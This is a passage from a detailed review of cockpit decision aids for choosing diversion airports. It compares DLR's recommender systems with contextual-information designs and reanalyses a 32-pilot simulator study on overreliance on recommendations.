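DLR has developed several overlapping systems for choosing an airport. The most experimental is the Intelligent Pilot Advisory System (IPAS). Würfel, Djartov and colleagues (2023), in *Intelligent Pilot Advisory System*, based the idea on interviews with pilots and intended the system partly as a platform for studying how crews work with AI. Djartov and Würfel (2025), in *Navigating Decisions in the Cockpit*, report that pilots found it helpful and liked having more options and a clearer structure for the decision. The researchers planned studies with more participants. Other IPAS work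 has examined explanations.

Developers can have a program learn from pilots' choices instead of setting the weights by hand. *Explainable AI for Emergency Landing Decisions* (Quintero Guzman, Suchan and Djartov, 2026) used a survey in which 46 people recruited through a DLR mailing list for pilots each ranked three airports in 12 situations. The paper compared a neural network with two models that learn if-then rules. One rule-based model picked the right airport in 86% of test cases, the neural network in 82%, and the other rule-based model in 78%.

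A "right" prediction here is mostly one that matches a calculated answer. Twelve situations are too few to train a model, so the researchers recombined the airports into 7,140 new situations and calculated the answers from each one's similarity to the originals. No pilot judged the new situations. The survey also described a fully working aeroplane and gave no reason for the diversion, although the aim was to model emergencies. Even a perfect model of this kind would reproduce what pilots prefer, including any mistakes they share. As of June 2026, IPAS is a demonstrator, according to DLR's *AI opens up new possibilities for air traffic control and the cockpit* (2026).

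A second DLR project, NICo, produced an assistant that ranks airports by a few equally weighted criteria. Paul, González Cabeza and Schmitz showed an early version to 14 pilots by video call (*Evaluation of an Alternate Airport Assistant Prototype*). Its criteria were distance, fuel on arrival, runway left after stopping, crosswind and forecast storm clouds. It used the TOPSIS method, which ranks airports by how closely they match a hypothetical airport with the best value on every criterion and how much they differ from one with the worst.

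The pilots worked through a jammed rudder on the way from Stockholm to Rome and a hydraulic failure between Marseille and Stavanger. They could not operate the program themselves because they lacked the software it needed. They rated most features helpful but liked a bar-chart comparison of airports least. Thirteen thought the program did not cover the airline's needs well enough. Suggested additions included maintenance, medical care and a second independent runway in case the first closed.

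Seven two-pilot crews later used a tablet version in DLR's full-motion A320 simulator. DLR (2025) reports that 11 of the 14 pilots said it helped them decide faster, which is encouraging but is not a measurement of time saved. *DLR Project NICo* (Gonzalez Cabeza, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the crews experienced little workload and concludes that the app lowers it. But all the crews had the app, and the malfunction they faced was not urgent, so their workload might have been low without it.

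EIAAA, the most ambitious of these systems, evaluates 16 categories of information, from runway condition to the political situation, and always shows the three best airports. The pilot can switch between a general mode and modes for medical emergencies, technical faults and landing as soon as possible, each of which weights the categories differently. The medical mode, for example, gives priority to flying time, weather, available medical care and the drive to the hospital. A coloured ring around each recommended airport shows its rating, so the pilot can see whether the first choice is rated much higher than the second.

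Niermann and colleagues decided against a design that could label several airports "very useful", because pilots would then have to do their own analysis, which EIAAA is supposed to spare them. A recommendation saves little time if the crew has to repeat the whole analysis, but accepting it instead of doing any analysis is automation bias.

EIAAA shows its three best airports throughout a normal flight, so that crews can compare them with their own plans when they have time. Niermann and colleagues expect crews to trust it more as its suggestions match their plans, but in Parasuraman and Manzey's model, complacency also develops through a long run of agreement. However, EIAAA also lets pilots investigate disagreements. They can replace the third airport with one of their own and see why it scores lower, which could teach them what the program takes into account before they depend on it.

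DLR is developing EIAAA further in the Hawkeye project, which runs from 2025 to 2027 and aims to bring the system close to market. Niermann and colleagues had earlier refined the interface in workshops with 18 airline pilots. They state that the system significantly reduces mental workload but report no workload measurements.

### How urgent is the emergency?

Greater time pressure may not make an airport recommendation more useful. Paul and colleagues deliberately avoided urgent malfunctions because they expected pilots to head for the next suitable airport without using the assistant much. The Georgia Tech comment about fire suggests the same. In the worst emergencies, the decision may be so simple that a ranking adds little, though a crew flying over unfamiliar country might still need help finding the nearest usable runway.

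At the other extreme, a crew with a minor fault and plenty of fuel has time to compare airports itself. A recommendation should help most between these extremes, when the crew has several real options and perhaps five or ten minutes to choose. An engine failure or a heart attack often fits this description. Most of the Georgia Tech pilots thought the aid would be most useful when workload and time pressure were high, which suggests that the useful range is fairly wide. But none of these studies measured how much time a ranking saves at different levels of urgency.

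### Testing the advice when it is wrong

These studies mostly show that pilots like airport recommenders, find them useful and say that they reduce work. That matters because crews will ignore a tool they dislike. But pilots' approval of a recommender doesn't show that they choose better airports with it. All the pilots preferred having Georgia Tech's dial, for example, but it did not clearly improve their decisions.

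None of these studies deliberately gave pilots a wrong recommendation to see whether they would follow it; Zhang and colleagues later did so in their study of 32 pilots. Pilots in the Georgia Tech and Toulouse studies often passed over the first airport, which is reassuring, but they had their own reasons, such as preferring a long runway or a familiar airport. A recommendation is harder to reject when it looks good on every criterion the software displays but is wrong because of something the software leaves out.

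DLR plans to have pilots fly the same simulated scenarios with and without Hawkeye, followed by trials on airline flights. The simulator comparison could finally show whether this kind of assistant saves time and changes which airports pilots choose. To learn about overreliance as well, DLR would need to include a flight on which Hawkeye's top recommendation is wrong, for example because it depends on a hospital that has just stopped taking patients.

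## The case for showing the situation and leaving the choice to the pilot

DLR could add hospital closures to Hawkeye's data. Opponents of recommendations would reply that the data would still lack something else, and that a pilot who has just read a recommendation will find it hard to think of what is missing. They want software to collect the facts and mark the ones that could cause trouble, without recommending what to do.

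Zelun Tony Zhang, who led the work on the tablet program in the Geneva case, defends this view in a doctoral dissertation, *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions* (2025). Zhang argues that software should help people solve a task instead of solving it for them. Every system leaves something out, and a recommendation leads pilots to start by checking the system's answer, which makes them less likely to think of what it omits. The dissertation therefore recommends that software support the steps before the choice, such as noticing that a nearby airport has become unusable and keeping a backup plan up to date.

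### Forward and backward reasoning

This argument rests on a distinction from *Forward Reasoning Decision Support* (Zhang, Liu and Hußmann, 2021) between forward reasoning, which works from the facts to a choice, and backward reasoning, which starts from a proposed choice and checks it against the facts. Software that produces a finished answer encourages backward reasoning, because whoever is responsible for the decision has to reconstruct how the software reached that answer, in effect making the whole decision again.

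The flight to Hamburg illustrates both. Suppose Hamburg closes and the tablet recommends Hanover. A captain reasoning backward looks for something wrong with Hanover. The weather is good, the runway is long and there will be enough fuel on arrival, so the captain goes there. Each check was sensible, but none covered other aircraft, because the table has no row for them.

A captain reasoning forward starts with Hamburg's closure, much as the pilot in the interviews did. The airport is closed to everyone, so many other crews will be heading for Hanover, and the captain needs somewhere to land without a queue.

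Starting from the closure would probably remind more captains of other aircraft than a column of good values for Hanover would. A captain could still overlook the traffic when starting from the closure, or think of it while checking Hanover.

### Objections to each step

Most pilots would agree that every system leaves something out. The four pilots Zhang interviewed for an early study worried less about AI being opaque than about unusual situations in which a crew has to depart from normal procedures. Some relevant facts are also hard to put in a database. For example, another pilot, interviewed later, had decided against a second approach in bad weather partly because the passengers already felt unwell.

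But a display without a recommendation has the same gaps. Without traffic data, a program can neither highlight the queue at Hanover nor account for it when ranking airports. Pilots also overlook things, such as the airports behind them. Incompleteness is therefore an argument against recommendations only if pilots handle missing information better without a recommendation.

The next claim is that a recommendation makes the pilot start from its answer. This may be true, but starting from an answer seems to do little harm if one tests it properly. Tim Miller, a computer scientist, describes evidence for this in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), even though he opposes most recommendations. In a study of trainee anaesthetists by Rudolph, those who fixated on their first idea did badly, but those who kept an open mind about every option did not do much better. The best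 decisions came from trainees who jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it.

However, those trainees were testing their own conclusions and presumably knew that these were guesses. A pilot may be less suspicious of a ranking from software that has been right before. Still, the finding suggests that the software could keep its recommendation but display the worst facts about that airport next to its name.

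It is harder to establish whether checking an answer makes people less likely to notice what is missing. Zhang and colleagues point to the long-known difficulty of passively supervising a machine that usually works. In an online experiment in Zhang's dissertation, 47 people read 50 short biographies and judged each person's profession with an AI's help. Over time, they spent less time on each biography, agreed with the AI more often and accepted more of its wrong answers. This also happened to people who did the work in ten short sessions at least an hour apart, so tiredness is probably not the whole explanation.

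Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, measured how much evidence people require before they accept something. Their 290 participants judged whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some had no help, some got a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and some could explore the evidence without a recommendation. The threshold for accepting a theme is

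$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)],$$

where $H$ is the share of real themes a person accepts, $F$ is the share of false ones, and $z$ converts each share into a position on the normal curve. A higher $c$ means that the person wants more evidence. For example, someone who accepts 50% of real themes and 10% of false ones has a threshold of 0.64. Someone who accepts 60% and 16% is about equally good at telling them apart, but has a threshold of 0.37.

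The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy. But people who got recommendations had thresholds for accepting a theme that were 0.19 to 0.34 lower than those of people without help, while people who only explored the evidence did not differ significantly from the unaided group. A lower threshold is not always worse. Here it was closer to neutral, because the unaided participants were reluctant to accept themes. But in a diversion, when other suitable airports are within reach, accepting an unsuitable airport is usually a worse mistake than rejecting a suitable one.

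One objection is that comparing the options uses up the pilot's attention. A captain who has to compare seven airports may have no time left to think about traffic, whereas one who is given the comparison could use the time saved to check what the software has missed. Neither experiment tested this, because the participants had no aeroplane to fly and no important fact was missing from the screen.

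Even if all of this is right, software could support the steps before the choice and also make a recommendation once the pilot has a plan. Zhang accepts this and thinks recommendations can be useful late in the process. A more basic objection is that the pilot's own judgement may be the weak point. The crew of Flight 3378 already knew that fuel was short, and needed someone to tell them to land. Zhang concedes that the dissertation takes a highly positive view of human expertise.

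### Continuous support

Zhang's group developed its alternative by showing pilots two mock-ups of a diversion assistant. *Building Trust by Supporting Situation Awareness* (Storath, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports on the first three interviews, and Zhang and colleagues brought the total to eight in 2023. The pilots watched by video call as the mock-ups were demonstrated in a scenario where a passenger had a heart attack, but they could not try the mock-ups themselves.

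One mock-up ranked airports by criteria the pilot had set. The other, called Local Hints, was an early form of the contextual-information design and used warning symbols to mark problems. Tapping a symbol showed the reason, such as a storm on the route or, in a medical emergency, a rescue helicopter that was often unavailable. The group calls this continuous support because the hints are there throughout the flight.

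The idea suits how pilots say they work. One recalled a diversion at Nice in which the crew consulted nothing when making the decision and carried out the plan they already had. The same pilot thought a crew could use Local Hints in a quiet hour to simulate a medical emergency and see their options. Continuous use would also make the program familiar. This pilot had experienced perhaps four or five diversions in twelve years, too few to get used to a tool that appears only in emergencies.

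The researchers then asked what the pilots would do if the airport that looked best lay in a no-fly zone missing from the system's data. Seven of the eight said they had to be able to rely on the system and did not want to think about whether it was correct while making the decision. "Then it occupies me more than making the decision myself," one said. So in emergencies the pilots did not want to calibrate their trust, as researchers often want users to do, by judging in each case how far to rely on the system. But they did not intend to trust it blindly. Six would double-check its information, and five would make their own decision before consulting it.

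Zhang and colleagues attribute this apparent contradiction to pilots wanting to use the system's information in their own reasoning instead of checking its conclusions. Hints make this easier. A pilot can check or ignore a warning about the wind at one airport without affecting anything else. A ranking depends on dozens of such claims, and the pilot has to accept or question it as a whole.

The pilots' answers can also support the opposite conclusion. They asked for a system reliable enough that they would not have to question it, and a very good recommender might satisfy them. One said software with so much influence on a decision should recognise things like no-fly zones. Hints have to be reliable too, because a pilot who depends on them will suffer if one fails to appear.

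The first three interviews suggested that pilots preferred the less obtrusive design, but of all eight pilots, five preferred the ranking and two preferred Local Hints. Five wanted a combination. Half the pilots saw the main difference between the two designs as visual, and some seemed to think the ranking would also help them plan ahead, which it was not designed to do. The interviews are therefore better evidence of what pilots need than of which design meets those needs.

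One pilot also said that if something went wrong, a screenshot from a certified system could help a captain defend the decision in court. This gives pilots a reason to follow a recommendation when in doubt, whether or not they believe it. Hints offer less legal protection because they leave the choice to the captain.

### Ecological interface design

Ecological interface design presents the situation as a picture of what is possible, rather than as a table like the one in Local Hints. The engineers Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen developed the approach around 1990 for industrial plants such as power stations. They reasoned that designers cannot foresee every fault, but that physical laws apply during all of them. The designer works out the limits these laws impose and draws them on the screen, so that operators can find their own solution within them. The word "ecological" refers to a school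 of psychology that studies how animals perceive what their surroundings allow them to do.

For a diversion, the screen might show a map with the area the aeroplane can reach with enough fuel left shaded. After an engine failure, mountains the aeroplane can no longer clear would appear as barriers. On Flight 3378, the extra drag from the landing gear would have shrunk the shaded area, and the crew could have watched its edge move towards Vienna. The map would not have labelled any airport "best", but it would have shown the crew that Vienna was going out of reach, which may be harder to dismiss than a list that puts Zagreb first.

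The edge of the shaded area is accurate only if the calculation behind it is. If the software had assumed that the landing gear was up, Vienna would have appeared well inside the area, and a clear picture of a wrong limit could be more persuasive than a wrong number. A crew may also treat everywhere inside the edge as equally safe. The method works best for fuel, height and runway length, which follow physical laws. It is less useful for showing the quality of a hospital or the number of crews heading for Hanover. Researchers have compared a display of this kind with direct advice in a helicopter simulator, but the task was to choose a route around obstacles, which is a more physical problem than choosing an airport.

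### Evaluative AI

Miller begins the proposal by comparing two imaginary friends. Bluster tells you what to do and then explains why. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you the evidence for and against it. When Miller asked an audience of more than 100 people which they preferred, only three chose Bluster, though the names would have biased the answers if the audience heard them.

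Evaluative AI is software that behaves like Prudence. Miller's example is a doctor examining a patch of skin that could be any of seven conditions. The software narrows these to three likely diagnoses without showing which is most likely. The doctor selects one and sees that the patch's colour and occasional bleeding support it, while its asymmetry and itchiness count against it, and can then check the others in the same way. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a working tool of this kind for skin cancer. With a similar tool, the captain on the Hamburg flight could ask about Hanover, then any other airport, and see the arguments for and against each.

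A captain who proposes Hanover and then looks for evidence against it is reasoning backward, but from their own answer. Miller's evaluative AI therefore fits how the successful anaesthetists reasoned better than it fits strict forward reasoning. It also addresses a different difficulty from continuous support. Zhang considers evaluative AI suitable for tasks where the main problem is comparing possibilities, whereas the pilots found that collecting the information took the most work.

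Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the idea on house prices. They calculated how strongly a feature $x$ of a house supports a hypothesis $h$, such as "this house is expensive", using

$$\text{weight of evidence} = \log \frac{P(x \mid h)}{P(x \mid \text{not } h)}.$$

If 60% of expensive houses and 20% of the others are well built, good construction is three times as common among expensive houses, so it has a weight of $\log 3$, or about 1.1, in favour of the house being expensive. A negative weight would count against that hypothesis. Members of the public who saw the evidence for all three price ranges made more accurate decisions than those who saw a recommendation and the evidence for it. They relied less on the AI when it was wrong, but were slightly more likely to go against it when it was right.

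Benk and Miller did not find this gain in accuracy with their word puzzles. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation also took longer, averaging 48.5 seconds compared with 28.9 seconds for those who simply got a recommendation. Miller intends evaluative AI for infrequent, important decisions when there is time to explore the options. It would suit a pilot who has an hour of fuel left and finds the airport closed, but not one dealing with a fire on board.

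The formula is also difficult to apply to airports. For a house's price or a skin diagnosis, $h$ is either true or false, but whether an airport is suitable depends on how someone defines "suitable". Before a program could calculate how strongly a 16-knot crosswind counts against Geneva, someone would have to write that definition and find enough past cases to estimate the probabilities. The definition would involve many of the same judgements as the weights in a ranking.

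Software can also ask questions instead of presenting evidence. Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Reflection and Forward-Looking Reasoning With Data-Driven Questions*, showed six spine specialists a program that asked, for example, when and where a patient had previously had surgery. The specialists generally thought the questions would not help them reflect much, because they already considered these things or thought them unimportant. They thought the questions would be more useful as reminders at the end of a long day, or for beginners. An airline captain might likewise get little from a reminder to check the wind, but could benefit from being asked where the rest of Hamburg's traffic is going.

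### Too many facts, and who decides which ones matter

The Local Hints mock-up had 21 rows of information for seven airports, or 147 entries, compared with 60 in the ranking mock-up. All eight pilots discussed ways to reduce the clutter, especially in Local Hints, and the ranking's cleaner layout was one of the main reasons most preferred it. A captain who is also dealing with a sick passenger and answering the radio may not find the relevant entry in time.

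Hints are supposed to solve this by drawing attention to the few entries that matter, but someone has to decide which ones those are. In normal flight, the mock-up showed a warning that heavy traffic at Frankfurt could mean a long wait. Once the pilot entered the medical emergency, it gave traffic less weight because the crew could declare an emergency. That is reasonable for a heart attack, since controllers give such a flight priority. If designers applied the same rule to a flight that had only lost its destination, they would play down the information that led the Hamburg pilot to avoid Hanover.

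The designers of Local Hints therefore judged what was important, just as the designers of a ranking do. But a pilot can see each of their judgements separately, whereas a ranking combines them into a total score. Tapping the entry for Frankfurt shows the reason for the change, and a pilot who disagrees can take the traffic into account without having to distrust everything else on the screen.

This works only for judgements that the display shows. Where the designers saw no problem or had no data, the pilot has no symbol to tap, and an airport without warnings can look like a recommended one. When Zhang and colleagues later tested continuous support, some pilots took the absence of highlights as confirmation of the airport they already had in mind.

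## The direct comparison: 32 airline pilots and three diversions

To test these arguments, Zhang and colleagues gave 32 professional pilots the same three diversions but different versions of the tablet program. Eight pilots had recommendations, eight had continuous support and eight had both. The other eight had a baseline version with the same map, airport table and raw reports, but no colours or ranking. The researchers expected recommendations to make pilots quicker but less careful, and continuous support to make them slower but more careful. They expected pilots with both to be quick and careful.

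The pilots worked for four German airlines. Thirty were first officers and two were captains. Their median age was 31, and they had a median of 2,500 flying hours. Ten had never flown a diversion. The groups had similar experience, with medians between 2,450 and 2,750 flying hours.

Each pilot sat alone at a desktop simulator of an Airbus A320, with the tablet beside it. Every flight began a couple of minutes before the trouble started. Pilots with continuous support could use those minutes to study the surrounding airports on the tablet, while the others could use it only after the trouble had started. All the pilots thought aloud and announced where they would land, but they did not have to fly there. The researchers encouraged them to consider whatever they would on a real flight, and told them that the AI considered only what was in the table.

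### Paris and Casablanca

All 32 pilots flew the three scenarios in the same order, starting with the engine failure out of Geneva. The researchers wanted this scenario to build trust in the tablet, and it went as planned. Thirty pilots chose Paris Charles de Gaulle, the program's top recommendation. One chose Lyon and one Paris Orly.

The heart attack scenario, on a flight between Tenerife and Munich, was meant to test how pilots react to a recommendation they dislike. The program recommended Casablanca, and the panel of four pilots had preferred Faro or Tenerife. But 31 of the 32 pilots chose Casablanca. Fourteen said they would generally prefer Faro, for much the same reasons as the panel, but Casablanca was about ten minutes closer and the passenger was in danger. Some who had flown in the region said many colleagues are biased against diverting to Africa, and that the bias was unwarranted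 here.

The tablet's advice had little to do with this, since seven of the eight baseline pilots also chose Casablanca. The result shows that a panel's answer can be an unreliable standard, because grading against it would have marked almost every pilot wrong.

It also meant that by the last flight, all 16 pilots who received recommendations had agreed with the program twice, although the researchers had wanted them to disagree with it once.

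### The trap at Hanover

The last flight was from Sharm El Sheikh in Egypt to Hamburg. About an hour before landing, the pilot received a message that a power cut had closed Hamburg for at least a few hours. The program's top recommendation was Hanover, the usual alternative, which has good ground connections to Hamburg. The researchers made the weather slightly worse at Berlin, Dresden and Leipzig, though still good enough to land in, so that Hanover would look better at first glance.

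The table had no information about the other aircraft diverting to Hanover, although the earlier Local Hints mock-up by Zhang and colleagues had a row for waiting times. Leaving this information out was a fair test of what pilots would think of by themselves, because the panel had brought up traffic at Hanover without prompting.

Some pilots ruled out Hanover because of the traffic. Others said they would ask air traffic control about the traffic, or had considered it but expected Hanover to cope. When the researchers told these pilots that Hanover was already running out of capacity, the pilots chose another airport. The pilots who still chose Hanover were therefore the ones who had not considered traffic.

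| Outcome on the Hamburg flight | Baseline | Recommendations | Continuous support | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose Hanover without considering traffic | 1 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Avoided Hanover because of traffic | 5 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Avoided Hanover only for other reasons | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Zhang and colleagues count every pilot in the top row as overreliant. The label doesn't quite fit the baseline pilot, who had no advice to rely on, or anyone who chose Hanover because the airline wanted it. "Overlooked the traffic" is a more neutral description.

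### How much eight pilots per group can show

Six pilots overlooked the traffic with recommendations and one did so with the baseline. To see how easily chance could produce that gap, suppose the version made no difference, so that the same seven pilots would have overlooked the traffic with either one. There are 11,440 ways to pick seven pilots out of 16. In 232 of them, at least six of the seven are in the recommendations group:

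$$p = \frac{\binom{8}{6}\binom{8}{1} + \binom{8}{7}\binom{8}{0}}{\binom{16}{7}} = \frac{224 + 8}{11440} \approx 0.020.$$

This is Fisher's exact test, and the result is below the usual threshold of 0.05. This version is one-sided, so it counts only the splits that look bad for recommendations. A two-sided test also counts the equally lopsided splits in the other direction, which doubles the figure to 0.041.

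The researchers used the one-sided version because they assumed that adding AI would make pilots more likely to overlook the traffic. That assumption is reasonable for recommendations but odd for continuous support, which they had designed to help pilots think.

They also ran three tests, one comparing each AI version with the baseline, and each extra test raises the chance of a false positive. The simplest correction multiplies each p-value by three, which gives 0.061 for the one-sided test and 0.122 for the two-sided one, both above 0.05. This correction is strict, but the result is fragile even without it. The uncorrected one-sided p-value would have been 0.066 if one more baseline pilot had overlooked the traffic, or 0.059 if one fewer pilot with recommendations had overlooked it.

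The size of the effect is even less certain. Pilots with recommendations were six times as likely to overlook the traffic, because 6/8 divided by 1/8 is 6. The researchers calculated a 95% interval for this ratio on a logarithmic scale:

$$\ln 6 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{6} - \tfrac{1}{8} + \tfrac{1}{1} - \tfrac{1}{8}} = 1.79 \pm 1.88.$$

Converted back, the interval runs from 0.92 to 39.18, so recommendations could slightly reduce the risk or multiply it by 39. Most of this width comes from the term 1/1, which reflects the single baseline pilot who overlooked the traffic. The formula's approximation is poor with so few cases, so the interval does not strictly contradict Fisher's test, but the factor of six is too uncertain to quote as an estimate of what would happen in service.

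Recommendations probably made these pilots more likely to overlook the traffic. The experiment alone is modest evidence for this, but the result fits Skitka's finding that students with an aid missed far more of the events the aid left out than students without one did.

### Recommendations against context

The disagreement over the two designs is about whether pilots overlook less with contextual information than with recommendations, but Zhang and colleagues did not report a test of that. They found a significant difference between recommendations and the baseline, but none between continuous support and the baseline. From this they concluded that continuous support had let pilots think more beyond the system's limits. This inference is a common mistake, because two results can fall on either side of the significance threshold without differing much from each other.

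Applying Fisher's test to the missing comparisons gives the last two rows here.

| Comparison | Pilots who overlooked the traffic | One-sided p | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations and baseline | 6 and 1 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Continuous support and baseline | 4 and 1 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Both and baseline | 3 and 1 | 0.28 | 0.57 |
| Recommendations and continuous support | 6 and 4 | 0.30 | 0.61 |
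| Recommendations and both | 6 and 3 | 0.16 | 0.31 |

If recommendations and continuous support were equally risky, a gap of at least two pilots in this direction would turn up about 30% of the time. The study was far too small to show whether context is better than recommendations or the two are equally good. If the true rates were 75% and 50%, researchers would need about 58 pilots in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a two-sided test. They would need about 27 in each group even for the larger gap between recommendations and the combined design.

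Seven of the 16 pilots who had continuous support, with or without recommendations, overlooked the traffic, and so did seven of the 16 who did not have it. Among pilots with the plain table, three more overlooked the traffic when they also had continuous support. Among those with recommendations, three fewer did. Context may protect pilots from a recommendation but distract them when there isn't one, though with groups this small the pattern could just as easily be noise.

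The case against recommendations weakens further if we count only the pilots who gave traffic as a reason. The researchers wanted to know whether pilots would think of traffic at all, and pilots could avoid Hanover without doing so. Two baseline pilots went to Berlin because it was closer, without discussing Hanover in any depth. The stricter count is five pilots for the baseline, two for recommendations, three for continuous support and five for both. The difference between recommendations and the baseline then has a one-sided p of 0.16. This count may be unfair to the two pilots who went to Berlin, who could have thought of the traffic without saying so, or might have thought of it if they had seriously considered Hanover.

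### The red cells

The plain table did best on the Hamburg flight, as the researchers had assumed it would. The colours seem to be part of the reason. Berlin and some other airports had slightly wet runways, with braking described as "medium to good", and the program marked this in red. Baseline pilots saw the same words without the red, and they either noted briefly that the condition was not critical or did not mention it.

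Many pilots with the AI versions also judged that the braking was not critical, but found the red highlights hard to ignore. One pilot with continuous support said that red always looks bad intuitively, so she had looked at Hanover even though she knew the runway was fine. Some others in her group looked for airports without highlights.

The hint influenced where these pilots looked even though they disagreed with it, which suggests that pilots may not be able to simply disregard such hints. A row of cells with one red entry can steer a pilot towards another airport almost as a recommendation would, although nobody has decided to recommend that airport.

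It also complicates the main result. The recommendations version used the same colours to show which criteria each airport failed, so the gap between six and one reflects both the ranking and the colours. With continuous support, which had the colours but no ranking, four pilots overlooked the traffic. If the colours explain the rise from one to four, the ranking explains only the rise from four to six. This split is uncertain because the versions also differed in what pilots saw before the emergency, but the red cells could well have done as much harm as the recommendation.

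Designers could fix this particular fault by making the cell yellow or leaving it white. Seven pilots stressed that highlights have to make sense to be useful. But the right threshold for highlighting depends on the flight. A slightly wet runway matters more for an aeroplane with damaged brakes than for one whose destination has lost power.

### Decision times

The researchers timed each decision from the moment a pilot called up the tablet, or switched it to emergency mode, until the pilot announced an airport. They compared every pair of versions within each scenario and corrected for multiple comparisons.

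| Scenario | Comparison | Time saved (95% interval) | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine failure | Recommendations instead of baseline | 85 seconds (−4 to 174) | 0.066 |
| Engine failure | Continuous support instead of baseline | 99 seconds (10 to 188) | 0.025 |
| Engine failure | Both instead of baseline | 119 seconds (30 to 208) | 0.006 |
| Heart attack | Both instead of recommendations | 82 seconds (−6 to 170) | 0.073 |
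| Closed destination | No clear differences | – | 0.66 overall |

After an engine failure, pilots were about two minutes faster with the combined design. This is the study's strongest statistical result, and it would remain significant after a further correction for testing three scenarios. Pilots were slowest with the plain table in this scenario, although it did best at Hanover.

Pilots were no faster with recommendations alone than with continuous support. After the engine failure they were 14 seconds slower, a difference well within chance. This surprised the researchers, who had expected the extra care pilots took with continuous support to slow them down. Their explanation is that a recommendation saves pilots the time needed to find a good airport, but they then spend that time reviewing it. This is a bigger problem for the case for recommendations than the Hanover result, because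 saving time is the main argument for them.

Zhang and colleagues also report that adding continuous support to recommendations made decisions significantly faster in the medical emergency, by 82 seconds. However, they count p values below 0.1 as significant in this part of the paper. By the usual threshold of 0.05, the difference is suggestive but not significant.

The timing method may also have favoured continuous support. Pilots who had it could study the airports before timing began, and after the engine failure they spent several minutes securing the engine before turning to the diversion. The measured times left out their earlier preparation. Preparing early would be a benefit in a real cockpit, since pilots can spare a minute more easily in quiet cruise than with an engine out. But the figures show that pilots did some of the work earlier, not that they needed less time for it.

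Urgency explains most of the remaining pattern. When a passenger's life was at risk, pilots mostly checked the nearest airport and went there, which takes little time even with a plain table. When Hamburg was closed and they had plenty of fuel, they took their time comparing airports, whichever display they had. The tablet's extra features saved time in the engine failure, which was moderately urgent and left several airports to compare.

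### What pilots did with each version

The researchers noted which airports each pilot considered in each of the 96 decisions and how the pilot chose among them. They found twelve strategies. Some pilots ruled out airports one at a time, and some recognised the best one at once. Others checked only the airport at the top of the table and looked for reasons to reject it.

When the program did not recommend their favourite airport, a few pilots relaxed or deleted criteria they thought unimportant until it did, and then felt that the result confirmed their choice. This is like going through FOR-DEC to justify a decision already made. One pilot could not get his favourite airport recommended however he changed the criteria, and this made him reconsider. That was probably the most useful effect a recommendation had in the experiment.

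The engine failure provides the best evidence that recommendations lead pilots to reason backward. All eight pilots with recommendations alone started from the program's suggestions, whereas six of the eight with continuous support came up with their own airports. In the medical emergency, pilots with continuous support had often prepared for something urgent before it happened, and planned to divert to Casablanca. Six of the eight pilots with the combined design used the recommendation to confirm an airport they already had in mind, while pilots with recommendations alone were more likely to start with the suggestion and then check it.

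The preparation was much less useful in the other two scenarios. After the engine failure, the pilots spent several minutes securing the engine. The aeroplane had moved in that time, so they had to find their bearings again. On the way to Hamburg, they had mostly prepared for an emergency that required a quick landing, so their plans did not apply when they needed a convenient airport near their destination. The researchers concede that pilots tended to fall back on backward reasoning after interruptions such as securing the engine.

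This is a serious weakness. Crews usually have a checklist to run after a failure, so they will often be interrupted between noticing a problem and choosing an airport. A plan made before anyone knows what will go wrong will also fit some emergencies better than others. Continuous support may still help, since its table stays on the screen after the interruption, but the pilot then has to use it under the same pressure as pilots without continuous support.

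It also leaves a gap in the explanation for Hanover. According to the researchers, continuous support encourages forward reasoning, which helps pilots think of things the system leaves out. But in the only scenario where they measured this, the preparation did not help. They could not tell from what pilots said whether recommendations had influenced pilots with the combined design differently from those with recommendations alone. Recommendations had not stopped pilots from looking further, either. All eight pilots with recommendations alone considered airports they had come up with themselves, often by asking what the airline wanted, but six of them still overlooked the traffic.

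Three pilots in the recommendations group ignored the program's suggestions on the Hamburg flight. Two of them thought of the traffic, and none of the other five did. This is further evidence for the theory, but it depends on two people, and pilots who think of more may also rely less on recommendations. The third pilot who ignored the suggestions went to Hanover, which the researchers also counted as overreliance.

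### What the pilots thought of the tablet

In interviews afterwards, 30 of the 32 pilots said the tablet's greatest benefit was putting a lot of information in one place, which even the baseline did. Several said it was essentially the table that crews at some airlines fill in by hand for FOR-DEC. The 14 pilots in the NICo project told DLR's engineers much the same. In DLR's *Study on the Next Generation Intelligent Cockpit* (2025), Dominik Niedermeier, one of its leaders, summarises their wish as a system that prepares and displays everything they need for a diversion.

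The pilots were divided on recommendations. Seventeen found them helpful or wanted the program to have them, and eleven rejected them or found them unhelpful. Those in favour liked concentrating on a few good airports, and some saw questioning a system's output as an ordinary part of their job. Four pointed out that software can correct human mistakes too, since it does not lose information under time pressure and may suggest a good airport the crew does not know.

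Pilots who opposed recommendations felt that these excluded them from the decision. One who used the combined design imagined seeing the answer at once and thinking, "if it says so, then we'll take Hanover." Another feared that a pilot who wanted to question the computer, decide independently and also use everything the system offered would need a very long time. The decision times partly support this concern.

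All the pilots accepted the highlights in principle. One said, "I have the feeling that I'm using the system," and not the other way round. Given the red cells' effect at Hanover, this feeling is not a reliable guide to how much the system influences pilots. Pilots may be more alert to a recommendation than to highlights because a recommendation is obviously meant to influence them.

The pilots had few questions about how the program worked. Three asked why it recommended a particular airport, and four asked how it weighted the criteria. Seventeen asked about the system's limits. They wanted to know exactly what a number included, such as whether the flying time allowed for the approach, whether the fuel figure included the final reserve, or whether the stopping distance accounted for a technical failure. A pilot who misunderstands one of these numbers can make a bad decision even when the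 program is working perfectly.

Several pilots suggested showing a recommendation only after the pilot has made a choice. One captain compared this to asking for a first officer's opinion before giving your own, because the first officer might otherwise just agree. Others wanted the program only to mark airports as suitable or unsuitable. One pilot asked for an empty column where pilots could add factors the designers had not foreseen. A pilot on the Hamburg flight could have used it to add traffic, but only if they had thought of it themselves.

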